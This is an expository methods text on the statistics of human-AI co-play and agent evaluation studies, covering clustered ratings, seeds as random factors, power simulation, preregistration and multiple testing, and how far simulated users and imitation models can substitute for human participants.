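A second rating from the same person is worth less than a rating from someone new, because generous raters tend to be generous every time. Suppose each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of r. To find how many independent ratings the data are worth, researchers divide the total by:

1 + (m − 1)r

If 100 people each give 12 ratings, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. The 1,200 ratings then estimate the average rating about as precisely as 185 independent ratings would. Even if each person gave a thousand ratings, the estimate would be no more precise than one from 200 independent ratings.

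The same correlation can make comparisons between agents more precise. If each person rates agents A and B six times each, how generously that person rates cancels out of the difference. The 1,200 ratings then estimate the difference as precisely as one rating each from 2,400 people would.

This gain shrinks if people disagree about which agent is better. If a tenth of the variance in ratings comes from individual tastes for one agent or the other, the 1,200 ratings compare the agents about as precisely as 1,090 independent ratings would. More ratings from the same people would measure their tastes more precisely, but only new people can show how tastes vary in the population.

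Treating all ratings as independent makes an average look more certain than it is, and ignoring who gave each rating can hide a real difference between agents.

### Agents and training seeds are samples too

The tested agents are a sample of what a training method can produce, just as the participants are a sample of people. If researchers test only one agent per method, adding participants makes them more likely to draw a false conclusion about the methods.

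Suppose researchers compare two equally good methods by training one agent per method and having each participant play one game with each agent. Scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck in each game adds variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two agents also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

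An ordinary test comparing the two scores will find a significant difference 73% of the time with 40 participants and 91% of the time with 400. A significant result usually reflects a real difference between these two agents, but it is an error to conclude from it that the methods differ.

Psychologists have long had this problem with words and pictures. A memory experiment may use 20 words, but the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about words in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests averaging over either the words or the people can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend using several examples of each category whenever the examples might differ.

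Judd, Westfall and Kenny presented a general solution in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) and extended it to more designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). In one of their examples, which closely resembles a test of training methods, a researcher compares two therapies for depression, and each therapist treats several patients. If the analysis ignores the therapists, a few unusually good ones can make their therapy look better than it is.

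*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis must allow for variation among words or pictures, even if they weren't drawn strictly at random, because the researcher could have chosen others. This reasoning can also apply to agents, which nobody draws at random from all possible agents. It fits training seeds especially well, since researchers usually pick them arbitrarily.

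How researchers should spend their budget depends on where the variation comes from. The next table uses the same invented variances and assumes that each participant plays one randomly assigned agent per method. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated difference and the true one.

| Participants | Games per person with each method | Seeds per method | Standard error in points |
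|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 13.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 5 | 13.1 |
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.8 |

The first row has as many people and seeds as the Overcooked study by Chaudhary and colleagues. In this design, doubling the games or the participants barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the seeds cuts it by a quarter. In the last row, every participant plays with agents that nobody else plays with. A study has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 38 points for the first design and 19 for the last.

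More seeds bring little or no benefit if agents trained with different seeds perform almost the same, or if the claim is about two finished products. Before recruiting participants, researchers can estimate the variation among seeds by pairing the agents with AI partners, although the variation may differ with people.

### The Hanabi ratings, reanalysed with agents in the model

In the 2025 Hanabi study, 241 participants each rated two of eight agents. Siu and colleagues used measures such as how varied an agent's moves were to predict the ratings. Most of these measures had a single value per agent, so the study had only eight values for each of those.

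The published p-values are consistent with an analysis that treated the ratings as about 480 independent observations. For example, the correlation between variety of moves and teamwork rating was −0.086, with p = 0.060. A correlation of that size gives p ≈ 0.06 with 480 independent observations, 0.18 with 241 and 0.84 with eight. Siu and colleagues note that the large sample contributed to their low p-values, and they also looked at the size of each correlation. But the p-values also don't account for the small number of agents.

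A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of sample. For participant i rating agent j, a simple version is:

rating = b₀ + b₁xⱼ + pᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here xⱼ is the measure of agent j's play, and b₁ is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The term pᵢ is how generously participant i rates agents in general, aⱼ covers everything else that makes people like or dislike agent j, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. In the lme4 package for the statistics program R, the model is `lmer(rating ~ x + (1 | participant) + (1 | agent))`. Leaving out the agent term means assuming that x explains every real difference between agents.

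If participants play several games with each of two methods, researchers can also fit a model in which the difference between methods varies from person to person. Judd and colleagues explain that this requires repeated observations. With only one game per method, researchers cannot separate a person's preference from luck in that game.

Eight agents may still be too few for the model to estimate how much agents vary. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which a model for yes-or-no outcomes needed at least 50 groups of 50 observations to give reliable estimates. Models for ratings may need fewer, but an estimate from eight agents is unlikely to be precise.

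A simpler alternative is to average the ratings for each agent and analyse the eight averages. A correlation across these averages would need to be at least 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.89 at the stricter level that Siu and colleagues used to allow for 18 tests. These thresholds don't show that their findings are wrong, because averaging removes most of the differences between people and could therefore produce much higher correlations than the published ones. Three of the agents were also versions of the same method, so even eight overstates the number of independent agents.

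The score a person achieved with an agent is a partial exception. It varied from person to person, so its correlation with the ratings is based on more than eight values, although each person contributed two of them.

A study would need about 29 agents to have 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 across agents. The same 241 people could have rated that many agents, with about 17 ratings per agent. Each agent's average would be less precise, which would weaken the observed correlation somewhat, but the study would provide far more evidence about what makes agents likeable.

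### Simulating a study before running it

Few co-play studies fit a standard formula, since they combine several games per person, several agents per method and ratings that depend on one another. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the study instead:

1. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting and estimate how much scores vary between people, agents and games.
2. Have a computer generate an invented data set with those properties and the planned numbers of people, agents and games.
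3. Run the planned statistical test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of data sets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The estimates are the hardest part. A small pilot can supply them, but ten people are too few to measure variation well, so researchers should also try higher and lower values. Published studies would be a better source if more of them reported the necessary details. In the review by Card and colleagues, 34% of the experiments did not report how many ratings each output received, and 28% did not report how many raters took part.

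The simulation also shows how much statistically significant results overestimate the true difference. If the significant differences in the simulated studies average twice the true difference, the real study needs to be larger.

### An audit of a study with 66 participants

In October 2026, Yang, Jeong and colleagues tested a method called PIP in a cooperative cooking game (*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*). Each player sees only the squares near their own character, and the PIP agent estimates where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. The researchers compared PIP with two earlier methods, GAMMA and GOAT (the latter from Chaudhary and colleagues).

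After a tutorial and a minute of free practice, participants played one two-minute game with each of three unnamed agents, in random order, and then ranked them. PIP came first for 48 of the 66 participants, GAMMA for ten and GOAT for eight.

PIP came first for 72.7% of participants, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 82%. If all three agents were equally popular, it would have come first for about a third, so its lead is not plausibly due to who happened to take part. The overall test of the rankings gave p = 0.000000006. Average scores were also highest with PIP, at 476, compared with 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA.

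The interval describes what would happen if other people from the same population played with the same three agents. Yang and colleagues say that participants were volunteers but do not report their ages, where they came from or how much they played games. If most were engineering students, the interval would apply to other engineering students but might not apply to anyone else.

It also leaves out variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues describe one agent per method and report no repeated training runs for the human test. If that variation had a standard deviation of 20 points, two equally good methods would almost never produce agents 106 points apart, as PIP's and GOAT's were. But in the three-player kitchen from *Beyond Partner Diversity*, the standard deviation between training runs was 31% of the average score. With that much variation here, two equally good methods would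 produce agents at least 106 points apart about half the time.

Other results in the paper make a lucky training run a less likely explanation. The researchers trained each method separately in six environments, and PIP scored higher than both GAMMA and GOAT with AI partners in all six. If the three methods were equally good, PIP would have a one in 729 chance of doing that. The lead was small in one environment, where PIP averaged 25.4 points and GAMMA 19.8, with large margins of error. The six results are good evidence that PIP beats the other two methods with AI partners, but they don't show that another PIP agent would also get about 73% of first places with people.

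The interval does not cover longer play either, because two minutes with each agent gives only a first impression.

Finally, the paper describes the ranking question in two ways, as how easy the agents were to cooperate with in the main text and as the overall collaboration experience in the appendix. People might rank an undemanding but dull partner differently on these two questions. The difference may matter little here, because PIP also had the highest average in all six survey categories, including predictability and subjective experience.

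A second study could fill most of these gaps without being much larger. We would learn more about the method by testing five newly trained agents per method with 70 participants from a described population than by having another 500 people play with the original agents.

### Several outcomes and a plan fixed in advance

A study that measures ten things has ten chances to find a difference by luck. If the agents do not differ on any of them and the measures are independent, the study still has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

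The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so ten tests would each have to reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it requires more participants. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 330 people at the 0.005 level, compared with 194 at 0.05.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and loses less power. Researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With four tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four pass, while only the first two would pass under Bonferroni.

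Yang and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 12 comparisons of survey ratings and, separately, to four comparisons of scores and rankings. Correcting all 16 together would have been stricter, but the weakest survey result (p = 0.00007) would easily have remained significant.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one primary outcome. Under the 2026 trial guidelines, they should name a single primary outcome, or a combined one with justified weights, before they collect data. If the primary outcome is which agent people choose for another game, researchers can power the study for that choice and report scores and ratings as supporting evidence.

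Corrections work only if researchers count every test they tried, including ones they left out of the paper. Preregistration makes this easier to check. The researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data, then report where they departed from it and which analyses they added later. For a co-play study, the plan should include:

- the main outcome and how the analysis will count ties
- the number of agents per method and the rule for choosing their seeds
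- the number of participants and when recruitment will stop
- the exclusion rules
- the statistical model, including its terms for participants and agents

Stopping a study as soon as the result is significant raises the false positive rate. Suppose a team compares the scores of two equally good agents after each 10% of its planned participants and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The team will find a significant difference about 19% of the time. Teams that want to check results early can use a stricter threshold for each test, as long as they choose it in advance.

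Preregistration doesn't make a small study informative or a poor question useful. Researchers who preregister can still explore the data, as long as they make clear to readers which results they predicted.

### When a study finds no difference

If 52 of 100 people choose agent A, the result is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the agents could be equally popular or A could have a lead that matters commercially.

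Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two agents are about equally popular. They first decide how large a difference would matter. For example, they might count the agents as equivalent if between 40% and 60% of people prefer one to the other. They then conclude that the agents are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for that share falls inside the range. If the true share is 50%, the test needs about 214 people for 80% power.

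Two agents can also appear equivalent when half of the participants strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, so researchers should ask participants how strong their preferences are.

A null result can also come from a game that is too easy, a question that people misread or an agent that failed to load. The guidelines therefore recommend that researchers list plausible failures in advance and say how they would detect them. Including a weak agent on purpose helps detect some of these failures.

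### Whether every study needs statistical power

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

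The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better information is available. At 0.3, a study that assigns each person to one of two agents needs about 590 participants for 80% power. Testing whether beginners and experts react differently takes about four times as many under the guidelines' rule, or nearly 2,400.

None of the co-play experiments in Overcooked or Hanabi comes near that number. Having each person play with both agents greatly reduces the number needed, but small teams could still be unable to meet the standard. The guidelines also advise researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 items improves research.

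Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They ran a pilot in which ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a practical task, five with an AI model and the internet and five with the internet alone. They concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure.

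They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage, including the number and type of their mistakes. In early trials, for example, an AI model told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An average completion rate would not have revealed this error, and developers can act on it without knowing exactly how often it happens.

Differences between people are a weak reason to give up on statistics, though, since larger samples and random assignment are designed to handle them. Descriptions of small groups are uncertain too. If one user in five makes a particular mistake, there is a 33% chance that none of five participants will make it. If all five make it, the true rate could still be as low as 48%.

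Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal, but suggest a rule of thumb for sample size based on how persistent users are. If a user has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, researchers should test about 100 people to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. However, testing 100 people gives only a 63% chance of seeing such a success at least once, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

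The disagreement is partly about what the study is for. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that decisions about AI in their field do not currently depend on a single yes-or-no answer. A company choosing which of two agents to release does need one, and a vivid description of ten sessions could easily lead it to choose the wrong agent. The guidelines also call for interviews, recordings and pilot studies to explain the numbers.

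A team with a new cooking agent could start by watching ten people play with it. If three of them complain that the agent abandons soups when a player walks past, the team can add that event to the game log, fix the behaviour in a second version and then have 194 people choose between the two versions.

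## When simulated people can stand in for participants

Recruiting 194 people to compare every new version of an agent with the last would be slow and expensive, so developers test many versions with stand-ins. In games, the usual stand-in is an imitation model, which learns from recordings to play as people do. For conversational agents, it is a simulated user, usually a language model told to act as a customer or student. Researchers use these models deliberately, unlike the automated respondents that enter online studies by posing as participants.

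*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that a simulated conversation costs a few cents. Developers can run a new batch automatically whenever they change an agent. Simulated people also make tests repeatable, because every agent can face the same partner, who never gets tired or learns from the previous agent.

### Imitation models of players

Researchers train an imitation model to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. Strouse and colleagues used one in Overcooked to help choose which agents to test with people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the same new agent came first with both the imitation models and the 73 participants. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) also cites an earlier finding that agents' scores with an imitation model correlated well with their scores with people.

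Other Overcooked studies give reasons for caution about using models in place of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded games in three kitchens and found that people played in more varied ways than the models did. The imitation models in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) stood still most of the time, perhaps because the recorded games had run too fast for people to react. An agent could score well with such a partner by doing all the work itself.

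Agents that train with an imitation model can also learn to exploit its habits. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) therefore scored those agents in games with real players rather than with an imitation model.

More data helps imitation models but does not fix all their failures. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) trained Hanabi models on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Teams of three pure imitation models still scored zero in about 71% of their games, because they often made the three mistakes that reduce a score to zero. The models then trained further by playing with copies of themselves, with a penalty for straying from the style they had learned, and zero scores fell to about 0.3% of games.

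The improved two-player models correctly predicted 63% of people's moves in games not used in training. When a hint was available, the models gave one on 45% to 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. These checks are good evidence that the models play like the people on that website, who follow a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. A beginner who doesn't know them would be a very different partner. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the models in games with people, which they call the ultimate check.

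The imitation models are kept private so that developers can't train agents to exploit them. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The run produces only a score, because an imitation model has no opinion of its partner. Scores with AI partners only weakly predict how much people like an agent.

### A comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated and real users. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests to an airline or an online shop. A written instruction gives the customer's goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent can read and change a database, and software checks the database at the end.

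A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead had 451 US residents from Prolific play customers in the same 165 tasks. Three people did each task, in three separate batches, and rated the agent afterwards. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, the researchers built an index from six scores. Four cover behaviour and combine simple counts, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, their similarity is:

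100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates match across five levels of task difficulty, and the sixth how closely the ratings match. The index is the average of all six. Comparing the batches of people with one another shows how high a simulator could reasonably score:

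| Part of the index | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information customers give, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| The agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

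Simulators were more cooperative than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to reveal information earlier. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person who typed fragments such as a name and postcode took eight. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest something else.

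The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also gave it higher ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Asking for more realistic behaviour did not reliably help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty more than twice as often as people did (in 13% of messages, compared with 6%). Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's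 success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people.

The index measures how closely simulated people resemble real ones, which is different from how useful they are as stand-ins. About two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from style and ratings, and about 4% from the agent's success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with real people by an average of 8.1 percentage points, which is no more than the difference between two batches of people. A team that only needs success rates might do better with that model than with DeepSeek-V3.1.

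The human data also has limits. Participants were acting out someone else's problem, and the researchers kept only the conversations that a language model judged to be good role-play. This filter may have removed conversations with careless or confused customers, whom a real agent would also have to serve.

### Some groups fit worse than others

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether simulators represent some people better than others. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent that used GPT-4o. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent completed them in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always.

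The agent's success rates with participants in the United States differed from its rates with the simulator by an average of 15.1 percentage points. With these participants, it completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time with the simulator.

The study design may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure success with the simulator. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so new runs would probably raise success on the hardest tasks, even with the same simulator. Reusing the runs does not explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks. New runs should raise success slightly on those tasks too, because the agent averaged 68% with that simulator across all 115 retail tasks.

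Differences between groups are harder to attribute to the design, since everyone did tasks from the same set:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
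| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. A company that relied on the simulator would overestimate how well its agent serves speakers of African American Vernacular English and not learn that they get worse service than other customers.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people. Human customers were more often the cause than simulated ones, for example because they misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Developers who studied only simulated failures could focus on the agent's execution errors and neglect how it handles confused customers.

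### Level, order and reasons

Whether these errors matter depends on the decision. In this invented example, three agents handle the same requests from people and from two simulators:

| Agent | Success with people | Success with simulator 1 | Success with simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 68% | 64% |
| B | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| C | 66% | 82% | 52% |
| Average | 58% | 75% | 58% |

Simulator 1 ranks the agents correctly, so a team could use it to choose agent C. But it overestimates every agent, so promising customers that C will solve 82% of their problems would be a mistake. Simulator 2's average is exactly right, but it would lead the team to choose the worst agent.

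A cooperative simulator can preserve the ranking of agents if its cooperation helps every agent about equally. The ranking can change when agents differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary, such as handling vague requests. Suppose agent D solves 80% of clear requests and 70% of vague ones, while agent E solves 84% and 40%. E scores higher with a simulated customer who always makes clear requests (84% to 80%), but D scores higher with real customers if half of them make vague requests (75% to 62%).

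Making a simulator seem more human does not necessarily make it better at predicting how an agent will perform with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulators with 483 human conversations in a later version of τ-bench. One method of adding personas to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made simulated conversations harder for a language model judge to tell from human ones, but it widened the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people from 21 to 34 percentage points. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 12 points, but the paper did not test whether that method ranks several agents in the same order as human participants would.

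*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether a simulator ranks agents in the correct order, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The study tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people asked agents to make things such as apps and designs.

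No simulator was best at all three. The one that ranked the nine agents most accurately had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67 with the reference ranking, meaning it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way. The simulator with the best overall score had a correlation of 0.44, or about 26 pairs. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent, but a language model had classified those reactions, so the reference ranking could contain errors.

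The researchers also checked whether tests of simulators detect serious faults by planting ten, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or pursuing a different goal. Four existing sets of tests each detected between none and six of the faults, while the researchers' own set detected all ten. The comparison favours their set because they also chose the faults. One of their measures scored simulated users who quit too early above the normal simulator, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people.

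Researchers also have to decide which human result a simulator should match. In the study with 451 people, participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 simulated conversations. Of the conversations rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the automatic check, almost the same as the overall failure rate of 57.3%. A simulator that predicts satisfaction well could therefore still fail to predict whether the agent completed the task.

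| Decision | What the stand-in must get right | How to check it against people |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent to release | The order of the agents | Test several agents with both and compare the order |
| What success rate to expect | The level of success, for each group of users | Compare success rates by group and task difficulty |
| What to fix | The reasons for failure | Classify failed conversations of both kinds |

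### Screening with simulators and checking with people

Simulators are most useful for debugging, because a failure can be worth fixing even if an unrealistic simulated user triggered it. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated users that can talk to an agent, click through its website and use mock versions of a company's systems. Developers can use them to stage rare situations, such as a student trying to move an exam less than an hour before it starts. The toolkit measures how many of its tools the agent uses in these conversations and counts the distinct failures. A language model identifies the failures, so someone should confirm them before developers make changes.

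Simulated people can also help screen agents. For example, a team with 20 versions of an agent can test them all with two or three different simulators and keep the three best. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that people then complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, and that the team report whether the agents rank in the same order as with the simulators.

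The human study should also test two of the rejected versions, chosen at random. If people do better with one of them than with a finalist, the simulators may have eliminated other good versions too. Agreement between the simulated and human rankings is also more convincing with five agents than with three, because a random ranking would match the human one only one time in 120, rather than one time in six.

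A human sample of ordinary size can confirm only large differences. With a different person in each conversation, the team needs about 80 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. It needs about 350 per agent if the rates are 60% and 70%. If the finalists are closer than that, the team can treat them as tied and choose by cost or by which one people prefer.

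The team should repeat the check when the simulator or the agent changes substantially. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A new agent may have a weakness that the simulator never exposes, especially if developers have tuned it on simulated conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the check after each change in the set-up rather than on a fixed schedule.

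### The case for wider use

*SimulatorArena* (2025) makes the strongest case for relying more on simulators. It used 909 conversations in which people got help with maths or with writing a document. When simulators were given a profile of each person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's own. The researchers considered this good enough to compare 18 AI assistants without recruiting anyone new. But this correlation leaves about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained, so it supports conclusions about large differences better than about small ones.

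Bodhwani and colleagues found the same limit with 25 versions of customer-service agents. A language model's ratings put the agents in nearly the same order as the automatic check, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the worse agent was rated higher 31% of the time. Both the ratings and the check used simulated conversations, so errors in the simulator's behaviour could have affected both without lowering the correlation.

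Replaying recorded sessions could make expensive human data last longer. Kantharuban and Mueller's method turns one person's conversation into a simulated user that can bring the same problem to later agents. A company could record a few hundred customers once and replay them with every new version. The recordings would gradually go out of date, since people change how they talk to agents as they get used to them. The simulated users also wouldn't represent any group that the company had not recorded.
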